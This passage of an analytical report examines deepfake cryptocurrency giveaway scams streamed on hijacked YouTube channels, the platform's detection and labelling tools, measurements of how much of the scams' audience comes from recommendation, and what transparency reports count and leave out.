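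The tool suits a fake advertisement that stays online for weeks, but it is a poor fit for a scam that makes its money in two hours. It cannot look for Musk unless he has enrolled. If he has, each match goes into a queue, where he or somebody working for him has to review it and ask YouTube to remove the video. YouTube may refuse if the video is parody or satire. Since August 2026, a likeness claim can block a video completely, but *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) describes the claim as a complaint from the person or their representative. The uploader can dispute it, for example by stating that the person gave consent.

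YouTube's help page describes a single scan of each newly uploaded video and doesn't mention livestreams. A stream has no finished file to scan until it ends. YouTube could check the picture during a stream, but it has not said that it does. If it scans only the recording, any match would come after the victims had paid. In 2022, YouTube took an average of about eight hours to remove streams that Vakilinia had already recognized as scams and reported.

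According to YouTube, a channel's owner, managers and editors can review matches in YouTube Studio, the dashboard for managing a channel. If Hoskinson had enrolled through his company's channel, a thief who took it over might have been able to open the queue, archive the match or turn the tool off. YouTube does not explain what protects the tool after a takeover. An enrolled person would be safer using a separate account.

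YouTube's likeness detection tool mostly doesn't stop scams that loop real interviews. According to the help page, the tool may match genuine footage, but YouTube won't remove it under its privacy rules, so the person shown has to make a copyright request instead. If the tool became fast enough to stop deepfake streams, scammers could go back to the real footage they used in 2022.

### AI labels

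YouTube also requires creators to disclose realistic video that they made or significantly altered with AI, and it labels the video for viewers. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* announced two changes in May 2026. YouTube moved the label to a more prominent place, directly below the player for ordinary videos and on top of the picture for short ones. It also began adding labels itself when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use that the creator has not disclosed.

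A thief is unlikely to disclose that a video is AI-generated, so on a hijacked channel only the automatic label matters. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* explains that the creator gets a notification of an automatic label and can usually reverse it by answering "No" to the question about AI. A thief who controls the channel can do the same. The creator cannot remove labels on videos made with YouTube's own AI tools, labels that YouTube applied after a manual review, or labels based on C2PA metadata, a record of how a file was made that some AI programs attach to it. Playing the clip through streaming software would probably remove that record. As with likeness detection, YouTube describes the process for uploads and does not say how it applies to live broadcasts.

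YouTube's disclosure rules don't require creators to say when they have cloned their own voice for a voiceover or a dub. In a case like Input Output Group's, a cloned Hoskinson on Hoskinson's channel looks like this permitted use. The only difference is that somebody else is operating the account. The thief would still be breaking other rules, such as YouTube's *Impersonation policy*, which bans using AI to make it look as if a famous person endorses a product, with or without a label. But the software would have to detect who controlled the account to tell the two uses apart.

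Even a correct label would not reduce the stream's reach, since YouTube says that a label alone does not change how it recommends a video. That policy is reasonable for the many honest creators who use AI, but it means that a label helps only if viewers notice it and draw the right conclusion. Someone who believes that Tesla made the broadcast may not find it strange that a car company used AI in its video.

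Arntz advises viewers not to worry about whether a video is AI-generated, because the request to send cryptocurrency first is warning enough. Similarly, Coinbase's system had no training on this particular scam, but it checked for promises to multiply money, false urgency and newly created wallets, which would be suspicious whether or not the video of Musk was real.

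## How much of the fraud's audience comes from recommendation

YouTube recommended the Champs Network stream to at least one person, a researcher at DFRLab. The stream displayed as many as 81,000 viewers, but nobody outside YouTube knows how many of them came from recommendations, how many were subscribers and how many were bots. The conclusion of the ranking argument depends on that breakdown.

### Amplification as a ratio

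The easiest way to compare cases is to divide the audience a fraud gets on a stolen channel by the audience it would get on a new one. A ratio of 3 means that the stolen channel tripled the scammers' audience. This ratio includes viewers who did not come from recommendations, so judging the recommender system requires splitting the audience by source.

**Recommendations** are views from the homepage and from the suggestions beside or after another video. They count as the ranking system's doing.

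**Subscribers** are harder to classify because they can reach a video in several ways. Notifications and the subscription feed depend little on ranking. But Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, said in an interview covered by PPC Land in September 2026 that people most often watch the channels they subscribe to from the suggested list beside a video, and that the subscription feed is quite small by comparison. Subscribers who clicked on "Tesla" in that list would count towards amplification, like those who found it on the homepage. Notifications may also bring hijackers fewer viewers than in 2024, because in April 2026 YouTube stopped sending push notifications to inactive subscribers.

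Search views count only partly as amplification. The viewer searched for something like the stream, but software ranked the results, so amplification includes only the views the stream gained by ranking higher than it would have on a new channel.

**Outside links**, such as a post on X or a message in a group chat, bring viewers without any help from YouTube's ranking.

Bought viewers are mostly bots, which cannot lose money. Bots can also push a stream into the recommendations, where real people find it. Those people count towards amplification only if the stolen channel's history made the bots more effective, as it did in the click-rate model.

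The following example uses invented numbers for one scam stream.

| Source of viewers | On a stolen channel | On a new channel | Does ranking supply them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,500 | 300 | Yes |
| Notifications and subscription feed | 600 | 0 | No |
| Search | 900 | 600 | Partly |
| Outside links | 200 | 200 | No |
| Bought viewers | 1,000 | 1,000 | No |
| Total | 4,200 | 2,100 | |

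The overall ratio is 2, but the ratio for recommendations alone is 5. Bots hide some of the effect, and without them the overall ratio would be 2.9. The stolen channel brings 2,100 extra viewers: 1,200 from recommendations, 600 from notifications and the subscription feed, and 300 from search. The recommender system is therefore responsible for a little over half of the advantage in this example.

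The ratio can mislead when the audience on a new channel would be tiny. In the earlier click-rate model, the scam clip got 120 viewers on the established channel and none on the new one, so the ratio is infinite even though hardly anyone saw the scam. The number of extra viewers therefore matters as much as the ratio.

YouTube already collects most of this information. Its reports to channel owners break down how viewers found each type of content, including livestreams, into sources such as search, suggested videos, notifications, channel pages and external sites. The categories don't quite match the ones above. "Browse features" combines the homepage with the subscription feed, though Beaupré mentioned a separate row for subscribers within it. "Suggested videos" includes links in video descriptions. Bots have no category of their own, and some might be counted under "direct or unknown",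 which covers typed addresses and viewers who are not signed in.

EMARKETER's *YouTube discovery rises as shorter attention cuts ad potential* cites a 2026 study by the marketing firm Metricool, in which 61% of unpaid views came from the feed of short clips, 11% from subscribers and 9% from search. These figures for ordinary channels are a poor guide to scams, because a fake Tesla event that runs for hours probably reaches viewers differently.

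### Counting 2,069 scam streams

*Give and Take* (Liu, Kappos and colleagues, 2024) provides the best measurement of the audience for these scams. The team came from Google, two universities and Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. The paper's YouTube data run from July 24, 2023 to January 21, 2024, so they are almost three years old.

The researchers' program used YouTube's API to search for current livestreams every 30 minutes. It searched for the names and symbols of the 20 largest cryptocurrencies, words such as "giveaway", "double" and "event", and names such as "musk" and "hoskinson". Every seven and a half minutes, it checked each stream's viewer numbers, recorded two seconds of video and collected recent chat messages. Two seconds were enough because the scams' QR codes usually stayed on the screen. In a two-week pilot, the researchers kept recording 41 scam streams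 after they spotted a code, and in half of them the code stayed up for at least 52 minutes.

The program then followed the links and QR codes to websites. Some sites blocked visitors from university networks or used other methods to avoid detection, so the program disguised its location and browser. The researchers inspected 4,611 sites by hand and kept those that ran a giveaway scam. In 26 weeks, with 11 days of outages, they found 2,069 scam streams on 1,632 channels, leading to 343 web domains. They also watched Twitch, a rival streaming service, during the pilot and found no such scams there.

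The median channel had 16,800 subscribers. The largest had 19 million, and the researchers thought it was "likely a compromised pre-existing channel". They did not establish how the scammers obtained the other channels. In 93% of the streams, the title, description or channel name contained a cryptocurrency keyword.

To measure the scammers' revenue, the researchers looked up payments in Bitcoin, Ethereum and XRP to the addresses on the scam websites. They counted payments that arrived during a stream or within eight hours after it ended, and excluded money from addresses they knew belonged to scammers. That left 638 payments from 399 senders, worth $1,932,654. About four in 100,000 views (0.0039%) led to a victim.

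Liu and colleagues published the number of victims and the rate, but not the total number of views. Division gives that total and some other useful averages.

| Derived figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total views | 399 senders ÷ 0.0039% | About 10 million |
| Views per stream | 10.2 million ÷ 2,069 | About 4,900 |
| Takings per stream | $1,932,654 ÷ 2,069 | $934 |
| Takings per view | $1,932,654 ÷ 10.2 million | 19 cents |

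These figures are calculated from other estimates, so they carry over any errors in them. The eight-hour window excluded about two-thirds of the payments to the same addresses. If all of them came from victims of the streams, the takings would be $4.7 million, or about $2,270 per stream and 46 cents per view. But some of those victims may have found the websites by other routes. If some of the views came from bots, the takings per real viewer would be higher than 19 cents.

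The averages also don't show how uneven the takings were. Twenty payments made up half of the money, and with 399 senders spread over 2,069 streams, most streams probably earned nothing. Each extra view gives a scammer another small chance of a large payment.

Google's 2021 study found hijacked channels on sale for $3 to $4,000. At 19 cents a view, a $200 channel would pay for itself with about 1,000 extra views, while a $4,000 channel would need about 21,000, more than four times the views of an average stream. A small amount of amplification would therefore justify buying a cheap channel. An extra view from a recommendation may be worth less than 19 cents, though, because someone who searches for a bitcoin event is presumably more likely to own bitcoin than a gaming fan who sees the stream on the homepage.

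### Why a keyword search cannot reveal the recommended share

Liu and colleagues concluded that scammers reached their victims through "organic viewership and search discoverability". Their data are consistent with this, but cannot show how much each contributed, because they had no data on where any stream's viewers came from. They also found all the streams by searching, so a scam that avoided cryptocurrency words and relied on the homepage for viewers would have been much less likely to enter the sample.

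The 93% figure is therefore partly, but probably not entirely, a product of the method. In the pilot, only about 55% of the streams that YouTube's search returned contained any of the search terms in their title or description. Scam streams contained cryptocurrency words far more often than that, which suggests that their operators wanted people to find them by searching. But the same words would also help the recommender system match a stream with people who watch cryptocurrency videos, so their presence doesn't show whether search or recommendation mattered more.

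Bitdefender, whose count covers part of the same period, found 1,370 streams in about nine weeks, or roughly 21 a day, compared with 12 a day for Liu's team. Its median channel had 2,260 subscribers, about a seventh of Liu's figure. Different criteria may explain some of the gap, since Liu's team required a working link to a scam website. But if YouTube's search favors larger channels, a sample built from search results would include too many of their streams. The typical scam stream would then have had a smaller inherited audience than Liu's median suggests, and perhaps fewer views.

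The figures may also be out of date. The October 2026 deepfake stream whose payments Coinbase blocked displayed more than 500,000 viewers, about a twentieth of the views that the 2,069 streams together received in six months. According to PPC Land, YouTube has counted a view from the first frame since August 24, 2026, which inflates the totals, so a new count would not be directly comparable with the old one.

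### The fake Nvidia keynote

On October 28, 2025, while Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave a keynote at the company's GTC conference in Washington, a deepfake of him was streaming on YouTube. According to Tom's Hardware's *Fake Nvidia GTC stream hosting deepfake Jensen Huang crypto scam* (2025), the fake Huang announced that the talk would start late because of a "crypto mass adoption event". The stream displayed a QR code for viewers to send cryptocurrency.

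About 20 minutes into the real keynote, some 90,000 people appeared to be watching the fake stream, which was the top YouTube search result for "Nvidia GTC DC". At one point the fake stream had 95,000 viewers and the real one had 12,000. TechSpot assumed that some of the fake stream's viewers were bots. PC Gamer's *A fake livestream featuring an AI-generated, crypto-promoting Jensen Huang* (2025) puts the official audience at about 20,000 and says it was unclear whether anyone had lost money.

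This doesn't prove that YouTube amplifies fraud on hijacked channels, because the reports describe a search result rather than a recommendation, and the people who searched were already looking for Huang. YouTube's software did rank a scam above the event it was imitating, and people who had searched for the keynote must have clicked on it.

It is also unclear whether the channel was stolen. It appeared as "NVIDIA Live", but Tom's Hardware reports that the channel behind it was called Offxbeatz, a name that suggests it had an earlier use. None of these outlets reports whether somebody hijacked the channel, bought it or had owned it all along.

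Even if Offxbeatz was stolen, its history probably doesn't explain its rank in the results, because it outranked Nvidia's own channel, which surely had a better record for Nvidia keynotes. The size of its live audience is a more likely explanation, and the operators could have bought part of that audience. If so, a new account with the same bots might also have reached the top.

### Channels that kept growing under a new identity

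Some security writers treat the benefit of an old account as settled. For example, Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals have built a business on YouTube's blind spots* says aged accounts come with followers and "algorithmic trust", but gives no measurement of that trust.

The closest evidence comes from *Chameleon Channels* (Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin, 2025), which followed 4,641 YouTube channels listed on Fameswap, a marketplace for social media accounts, between October 2024 and March 2025. YouTube gives each channel a permanent identifier, so the researchers could track channels after the listing even if their names changed. They called a channel repurposed if its new name and handle had no visible connection with the old ones and its description did not mention its past. They found 1,024 repurposed channels, with more than 193 million subscribers in total. Of these channels, 286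 went on to post financial content, which included cryptocurrency and gambling.

The researchers compared subscriber counts from four weeks before the change of identity to 12 weeks after it, using listed channels that had not changed identity as a control group. The control channels kept growing slightly, which the researchers attributed to YouTube still recommending their old videos. The repurposed channels grew faster on average, often much faster. YouTube removed them no more often than it did the control channels, and about 85% of each group was still online after 200 days.

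This is good evidence that changing a channel's identity does not make subscribers leave in large numbers or make YouTube cut the channel off. It also weakens the idea that YouTube routinely wipes out a channel's advantages when its name and subject change. If YouTube did that, the second premise of the ranking argument would fail.

The study does not give an amplification ratio, because its control group consisted of other old channels, many of them perhaps idle, rather than new channels posting the same videos. A buyer who has just paid for a channel is likely to upload a lot, and the new videos might have attracted subscribers on a fresh account as well. Some buyers may have added fake followers gradually, although the researchers saw no sudden jumps of the kind that bulk purchases produce. The channels were also on sale openly, and most of the new operators presumably planned to keep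 them for months, whereas growth over 12 weeks comes too late for a hijacker who needs viewers within two hours.

Asking prices suggest that buyers expect more than a high subscriber count. An earlier study priced fake followers at $16.52 per 1,000, and Cuevas and colleagues found that the median asking price for real channels was well above that rate in some categories. Buyers may be paying for recommendations, for subscribers who might click, or for the impression a large channel makes on visitors. Known sales averaged $731, compared with an average asking price of $5,400, but the researchers suspected that larger deals happen in private.

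### AI-made channels with billions of views

Two investigations suggest that many new YouTube channels full of AI-generated video find an audience, which would be hard if YouTube widely recommended videos only from channels with a long record.

DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*, from March 2026, describes 26 channels that publish political videos in English and Russian. Most of the videos have synthetic voices, and five channels have AI-generated newsreaders. The channels mix real news with invented events, such as the destruction of the Ukrainian port in Mykolaiv. Together they had 1.97 million subscribers and more than 1.8 billion lifetime views, or over 900 views per subscriber. This ratio led DFRLab to suspect that recommendations had spread some of the videos well beyond the channels' own audiences.

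Indicator, a news site, found 24 channels devoted to AI-generated court cases and police footage, with more than 1.7 billion views in total. Two other channels in the same niche got over a million views with deepfakes of the former special counsel Jack Smith.

These totals are weaker evidence than they seem. DFRLab found that several of the 26 channels opened before 2025, one of them in 2007, and suggested that someone may have repurposed them as content farms. If so, their lifetime views would include the previous owners' videos, a problem that also affects Bitdefender's figures for hijacked channels. One channel accounts for more than a billion of the 1.8 billion views. Indicator excluded a channel with over 800 million views because it had only recently switched to legal videos, but does not explain how the operators of the other 24 channels obtained them.

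Still, DFRLab found that several of the accounts were opened in waves during the spring and summer of 2025, as would be expected if operators were building a network from scratch. YouTube's system, as Beaupré described it, can recommend new channels like these. He said that when YouTube has no viewer history for a channel, parts of the system match a video's topic with people who like that topic. The system also learns separately how subscribers and non-subscribers respond, so a video can do badly with one group and well with the other.

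Even if a stolen channel's gaming fans ignore a fake Tesla event, YouTube could still show it to people who watch Tesla videos, so the channel's old audience is less of a handicap than it might seem. But YouTube could also find those viewers for a new channel, which would reduce the stolen channel's advantage.

These channels have more time to find an audience than a giveaway scam does. The operators of an AI video farm can publish hundreds of cheap videos and wait. Many of the war videos had view counts in single digits, but a few successes made up for them. A livestream scam has only a few hours. The AI-made channels show that a channel can eventually reach a large audience without an established record, but not whether a record helps a scam reach one within hours.

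### What outsiders can measure

Researchers who audit YouTube from outside often use sock puppets, which are automated browsers that imitate viewers and record what the site shows them. Two audits from 2026 used this method, but neither measured scam streams. *Empire Amplifier*, a study of colonial content in YouTube's recommendations, ran sock puppets on computers in Kyrgyzstan with the language set to Kyrgyz. It recorded the homepage, search results, autoplay and the list beside each video separately, as a study of scams would need to. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* sent sock puppets to different kinds of news articles and then checked whether their YouTube homepages changed.

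An audit of scams could work similarly. Some sock puppets would watch videos about Tesla and cryptocurrency, others would watch gaming videos, and all of them would reload the homepage every few minutes, day and night. The researchers would then compare the scams that appeared on the homepages with a list of streams found by keyword search, as Liu's team did. Any scams on the homepages would show that the system recommends them, but not how many real people clicked or whether the same scam on a new channel would have appeared as often.

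*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022) recorded which page real users had been on immediately before they opened a YouTube video. Links from outside YouTube accounted for 52.4% of visits to videos from "alternative" channels and 46.6% of visits to those from extremist channels, compared with 41.7% for mainstream media. The YouTube homepage and other YouTube videos accounted for a smaller share of visits to alternative and extremist channels than to mainstream ones.

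Giveaway scams are hard to study with a panel because any one viewer rarely sees them. Help Net Security puts YouTube's active users at 2.53 billion. Liu's 10 million views, spread evenly over that many people, would come to about four views per 1,000 users in six months. A panel would need around 100,000 people to record 400 views in that time. Recruiting cryptocurrency owners would help, but they might find the streams differently from other viewers.

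Recent research on scam videos does not show how much of their audience comes from recommendation. *Beyond Metadata* (2025) is about how software can detect scams on YouTube, and it does not measure where viewers come from. Its annotators labeled 120 of 200 hand-checked videos as scams, including fake game hacks and promises of easy money.

Owners who have recovered a hijacked channel may be able to see the hijacker's stream in their YouTube reports, including its traffic sources and peak audience, if the data survive the stream's removal. If a few dozen owners published those reports, they would provide the first direct evidence of the share of the audience that came from recommendation. The sample would not be random and would include no new channels, but it would be better evidence than a screenshot of a viewer count.

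### The same video on different channels

To isolate the effect of a channel's past, researchers need to compare copies of the same video. *The Untold Story of the Clones* (Borghol, Ardon and colleagues, 2013) did this with harmless videos. It studied 48 sets of near-identical YouTube uploads, 1,761 videos in all, using data collected between February 2010 and April 2011. Since the videos in a set had the same content, differences in their popularity had to come from something else.

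For a brand-new video, the uploader's previous views were the best predictor of how many views it would have after six months. A model that used only those views and which set the video belonged to explained about 64% of the variation. Some of that came from the content, because certain sets were more popular than others. A similar model that used the uploader's age instead of previous views still explained 25%, although age on its own explained only 2%, so the previous views added roughly 40 percentage points. Within a week, the video's own view count had become as good a predictor.

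That pattern resembles the click-rate model, in which a channel's past matters most at the start, but it does not prove that YouTube's software was responsible. Big uploaders were often companies, which could advertise and already had subscribers. Search accounted for most of the difference between the most popular copies and the rest, while the less popular copies got most of their views from related videos. YouTube has replaced much of its recommender system since 2011, so the size of the effect is only of historical interest.

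The design is more useful than the numbers, because giveaway scammers constantly produce clones. Thirteen of the 18 streams that Vakilinia found in 2022 used the same interview. Liu's 2,069 streams led to only 343 domains, about six streams per domain, and many streams that shared a website probably shared a video too. Researchers could compare streams that promoted the same site on channels of different sizes to see whether the larger channels drew more viewers. However, criminals may keep their best clips and most of their bots for their best channels, which would make those channels look more effective than they are. The comparison would also need enough scams on new accounts.

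### A comparison that would settle it

YouTube could measure the ratio directly, because it controls the ranking and sees where every viewer comes from. The cleanest method would be an experiment on channels that change their name and subject. For a random half of viewers, YouTube would rank each channel's next streams as it does now. For the other half, it would rank them as if the channel were new, ignoring the channel's record and the viewer's history with it. Notifications, the badge and the subscriber count would stay the same for everyone, so any difference between the groups would come from ranking.

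YouTube would have to keep the two groups' results separate, since clicks from one group would otherwise raise the stream's position in the other. It would also need to exclude viewers it identified as bots. Once it knew which of the renamed channels had carried scams, it could calculate the amplification ratio for recommendations by dividing the number of real viewers who came from recommendations under ordinary ranking by the number who came when ranking ignored the channels' past.

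The experiment wouldn't show anyone more fraud, since half of the viewers would keep the current ranking and the other half would probably see less. Some honest creators who had changed the kind of videos they make would lose part of their reach for a few days. Beaupré said in an interview that YouTube runs hundreds of experiments at any time, so the burden of this one seems modest.

The ratio would not be enough to decide what to do. YouTube would also need the share of the scams' real viewers that recommendations supply, which it can read from the traffic sources. Together they give the fraction of the audience that would disappear if ranking ignored a renamed channel's past:

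fraction removed = recommended share × (1 − 1 / ratio)

If recommendations supply 5% of the real viewers and have a ratio of 5, ignoring an account's past would remove only 4% of the audience, and YouTube would do better to work on search results or stolen logins. If recommendations supply 60% and have a ratio of 2, the same change would remove 30%.

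## What platform transparency reports count and leave out

YouTube, Meta, TikTok and X publish a lot about how they enforce their rules, partly because European law requires it. Most of the figures are counts of removals, and few concern audiences. The categories closest to hijacking combine it with impersonation. YouTube has published neither the amplification ratio nor the share of a scam's viewers who came from recommendations.

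### Channels removed for spam and scams

YouTube's main transparency report is Google's quarterly *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*. In one quarter between mid-2023 and early 2025, YouTube terminated 4,822,176 channels, 87% of them for "spam, misleading and scams". YouTube terminates a channel that gets three strikes (penalties for breaking the rules) in 90 days, commits one act of severe abuse or exists only to break the rules.

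This count includes a hijacked channel only if YouTube terminates it, not if YouTube simply returns it to its owner. Linus Tech Tips and its two sister channels were presumably counted, because YouTube terminated all three. Champs Network may not have been, since its old videos were back minutes after the scam ended.

It is also unclear whether YouTube would have counted a fake Tesla channel under misinformation or under spam and scams. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, YouTube began filing channel terminations for impersonation under "misinformation" in 2023. For April to June 2025, it moved some terminations for deceptive practices into the spam and scam category. In the same revision, YouTube began counting each channel only once, even if it had broken several rules, so older totals are not comparable with newer ones. The Business & Human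 Rights Resource Centre (2025) quotes a *Guardian* article from December 2025 that put removals at more than 2.1 million channels. If that is a quarterly figure, part of the drop from 4.8 million may come from the new way of counting.

Even if YouTube's spam and scam category counted every hijacked channel, ordinary spam would far outnumber them. Bitdefender found about 9,000 malicious livestreams in 2024, or 2,250 a quarter. If each had been on a different channel and YouTube had terminated them all, they would have made up about 0.05% of the spam and scam removals, so hijackings could double without visibly changing the total.

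Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* explains that the report also leaves out removals for privacy and copyright violations. People use YouTube's privacy process to request the removal of deepfakes of themselves, so the report would not count a Musk deepfake that YouTube removed this way. Google also excludes flags when their volume is suspicious or exceptionally high, so the data might omit flags from a fan community that reported a hijacked stream all at once.

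### The violative view rate

YouTube's violative view rate is the estimated share of all views that go to videos that break its rules. YouTube calculates it by having reviewers check a sample of viewed videos. The rate's 95% confidence interval accounts for chance in the sampling but not for reviewers' mistakes.

The rate excludes livestreams until YouTube converts them into ordinary videos. A livestreamed giveaway scam could therefore enter the sample only if its recording stayed online after the broadcast, when most victims had presumably already paid. YouTube also omits spam, because it mostly deals with spam by removing whole channels. Google does not specify whether "spam" here includes scams, which the rest of the report puts in the same category. If it does, the rate excludes the recordings too.

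Including the scams would hardly change the violative view rate. Liu and colleagues found 2,069 scam streams, which had about 10 million views in six months. If YouTube's 2.5 billion users each watched five videos a day (an invented figure), there would be about 2.3 trillion views over the same period, and the scams would account for roughly four in every million. If the violative view rate were 0.1%, or 1,000 views per million, adding the scams would raise it to about 1,004.

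YouTube would probably not detect such a change. If it reviewed a sample of 100,000 views, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 200 views per million, more than forty times the scams' total share of views. Most samples of that size would contain no scam views.

Yet victims of those streams lost at least $1.9 million, half of it in 20 payments that averaged about $48,000 each. A violative view rate counts someone who sends $48,000 the same as someone who closes the page after three seconds, so even an accurate rate is a poor measure of fraud. A rate weighted by losses would be more useful, but YouTube cannot see the payments.

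### YouTube's count of hijacking and impersonation

The closest YouTube comes to a figure for hijacked channels is in its report as a signatory of the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, though the report has little to do with cryptocurrency. Signatories report on an agreed list of manipulative tactics, the fifth of which is account hijacking or impersonation.

YouTube's *Report March 2026* (2026) gives 13,308 channels and 7,316 videos removed in the EU under that heading in the second half of 2025. The channels made up 1.1% of the related channel removals. YouTube warns that the figures may be too high because it matched each tactic to its own broader rules.

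Most of the 13,308 channels were probably impostors rather than stolen accounts. Bitdefender's 2024 count comes to about 4,500 cryptocurrency scam streams across YouTube in six months, a third as many as the channels removed in the EU alone. This comparison is rough because hijackers also run other frauds.

YouTube groups the removed videos by view count. The table compares them with all videos removed worldwide in the earlier quarter covered by the enforcement report.

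| Views before removal | All removed videos | Hijacking or impersonation, EU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 8.6% |
| 1 to 10 | 25.3% | 5.2% |
| 11 to 100 | 9.5% | 21.4% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 6.5% | 36.3% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2.6% | 20.1% |
| More than 10,000 | 1.3% | 8.4% |

About 28% of the videos in the hijacking and impersonation group had more than 1,000 views, compared with 4% of all removed videos. Two countries account for much of the difference. YouTube attributed 268 of the group's videos to Lithuania, and 257 of those had more than 10,000 views, which suggests a single operation. Only 612 videos in the whole group had that many views. Ireland had 751 videos with more than 1,000 views. Without these two countries, the share falls to 17%, still more than four times the share for all removed videos.

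This could be expected whether or not stolen accounts brought an audience with them. YouTube's software catches many prohibited videos at upload, before anyone has watched them, but it may be worse at recognizing an impostor. A video that stays up longer collects more views on any kind of account. YouTube does not publish how long the videos were online or how viewers found them.

The figures probably miss many of the most relevant cases too. YouTube removed almost twice as many channels as videos under this heading, and it seems to count videos removed along with their channel separately. If so, the view counts would exclude scam streams on terminated channels. In the enforcement report, 54 million videos were removed with their channels in a single quarter, nearly six times the number removed individually.

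Deepfakes fall under a separate heading, deceptive manipulated media, and YouTube removed 779 videos under it in the EU in those six months. A deepfake on a stolen channel could fall under both headings, but YouTube does not say how many videos did. It says it does not provide a finer breakdown because the tactics do not correspond neatly to its own rules.

### The EU's reports and its database

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report on their moderation every six months. Since July 2025 they have had to use a common template, and the first reports in that format came out in February 2026. A copy of the template filled in by the telecom company GlobalConnect (2026) has a row for "Impersonation or account hijacking" under scams and fraud. This row combines hijacked accounts with impersonation,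 as the disinformation code does.

Reporting hijacking and impersonation together hides whether a scam ran on a stolen account. A fake Tesla stream on a stolen gaming channel involves both, while the same stream on a new account involves only impersonation. Researchers would need separate counts to compare the two cases.

Platforms don't always use the specific categories available in their reports. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), by a Danish government center for social media, technology and democracy, compares eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and finds about 240 million moderation decisions in vague "other" categories. These made up 70% of Facebook's decisions, 49% of Instagram's and 29% of TikTok's. At X, about 90% of decisions concerned illegal products, scams or fake accounts, and most of those were against inauthentic accounts such as bots. It is unclear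 whether X would count a hijacking victim's suspended account as inauthentic.

In the EU figures, violence, hate and similar content made up 55% of YouTube's decisions and the protection of minors 37%, which leaves about 8% for everything else, including scams. Spam and scams account for 87% in the enforcement report, but that is a share of terminated channels. The EU figures count every kind of decision, and most of YouTube's decisions remove individual items.

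The EU reports include one measure of speed. YouTube's median time to act on a notice from a "trusted flagger", an organization that the authorities have recognized as expert at spotting illegal content, was 21 hours. Giveaway scams can make their money within two hours. The 21-hour median is based on only about 13 notices a month on all subjects, and YouTube presumably acts faster on some scams that it finds itself. The measurement also starts at the notice, so if a notice arrived ten hours after a takeover and YouTube acted an hour later, the recorded time would be one hour.

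Meta and TikTok publish larger numbers elsewhere, with similar gaps. In 2025, Meta removed more than 159 million scam ads and 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centers, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). It removed 92% of the ads before anyone reported them. TikTok says it removed more than 98% of videos that broke its integrity and authenticity rules "proactively" in the second half of 2025. Both percentages measure how often the platform noticed a violation first. If someone watches a video, loses money and never reports it, a later removal still counts as proactive.

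TikTok reported about 112 million removals in the EU in the second half of 2025 (Mobile Marketing Reads, *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*) and about 104 million in the first half of 2026 (Shopifreaks, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, 2026). The fall could mean fewer violations or less effective detection. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* argues that counting an automated system's actions cannot show how often it was wrong, because that takes human judgment.

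The EU also keeps a database of individual moderation decisions. Whenever a platform removes or restricts something, it must give the affected user a statement of its reasons and send the Commission a version without personal data. In mid-June 2026, the European Commission's site showed about 2.25 billion of these statements in a search of the previous six months.

The database can be more specific than any report because each record describes one decision. The format in the European Commission's *API and Schema* has a keyword for impersonation or account hijacking and a content type for synthetic media. Searching for both would produce something like a list of deepfakes on stolen or impostor accounts. But the keyword is optional, so the list would include only the cases that platforms chose to label.

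Each record also has the date of the content and the date from which the decision applied, so the time to removal can be calculated only in whole days. The Champs Network stream ran from the afternoon until 9:33 p.m., so a record of its removal that evening would show a delay of zero days, as would a record of a stream that YouTube stopped after one minute. The sample record in the Commission's documentation has no field for views, recommendations or earlier changes to the account's name.

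### Restored channels and the 99% claim

None of these figures shows how many stolen accounts their owners recovered. Google's enforcement report covers appeals and reinstatements, but it presumably leaves out owners who regain their login without appealing a removal.

Outside review does not supply the information missing from platforms' reports. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and platforms out of court. In the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, platforms were "unable or unwilling" to supply the content it needed, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). An owner whose account was suspended for a hijacker's broadcast might therefore be unable to get an independent decision based on the broadcast itself.

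The best-known recovery figure is still from October 2021, when Google wrote in a list of security improvements that YouTube had "detected and auto-recovered over 99% of hijacked channels". Google did not say how many channels had been hijacked, over what period, how long recovery took or how many people saw the scams in the meantime. In the same post, Google mentioned about 4,000 restored accounts but did not say whether these were the 99%.

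Suppose thieves hijack 1,000 channels, each scam lasts two hours, and YouTube recovers 990 of the channels after three hours. The recovery rate is 99%, but every scam has already finished. If YouTube had recovered the same 990 channels within a minute, the rate would still be 99%, but the thieves would have made almost nothing.

The rate also depends on which hijackings YouTube knows about. If YouTube recovered 990 of 1,000 known hijacked channels but missed another 500 that their owners had abandoned, the true recovery rate would be 66%, while YouTube's records would still show 99%. Bitdefender's discovery of 1,190 hijacked channels in nine weeks of 2023 is therefore compatible with the claim, though it shows that recovery did not stop scams from going out.

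The figure is five years old, and the quarterly enforcement report has no recovery measure to update it. The figure has been an even weaker guide to the present since YouTube introduced automatic pauses in October 2026.

Google publishes far more detail about government-style propaganda than about hijacked channels. *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) lists the channels Google terminated in each campaign, including 110 linked to Chile and 13 linked to Argentina in April, with the language and political aim of each group. A bulletin on hijacking in the same format could give the number of channels taken, the number restored and the median time from hijacking to restoration.

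### Laws that could produce the missing numbers

Three duties in the DSA could help show whether ranking amplifies fraud on stolen accounts. One is Article 27, which requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most important criteria and why they matter. This could make YouTube state whether a channel's past results affect how its next video is recommended. However, the article does not require audience figures, and a platform can comply with a paragraph about "engagement" that doesn't say whether past results matter.

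Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including the spread of illegal content such as fraud. Platforms must also consider how their recommender systems and the "inauthentic use" of their services influence these risks. A deepfake scam on a hijacked channel fits that description well. But the law does not specify which numbers to include, so a platform could discuss hijacking without giving any counts.

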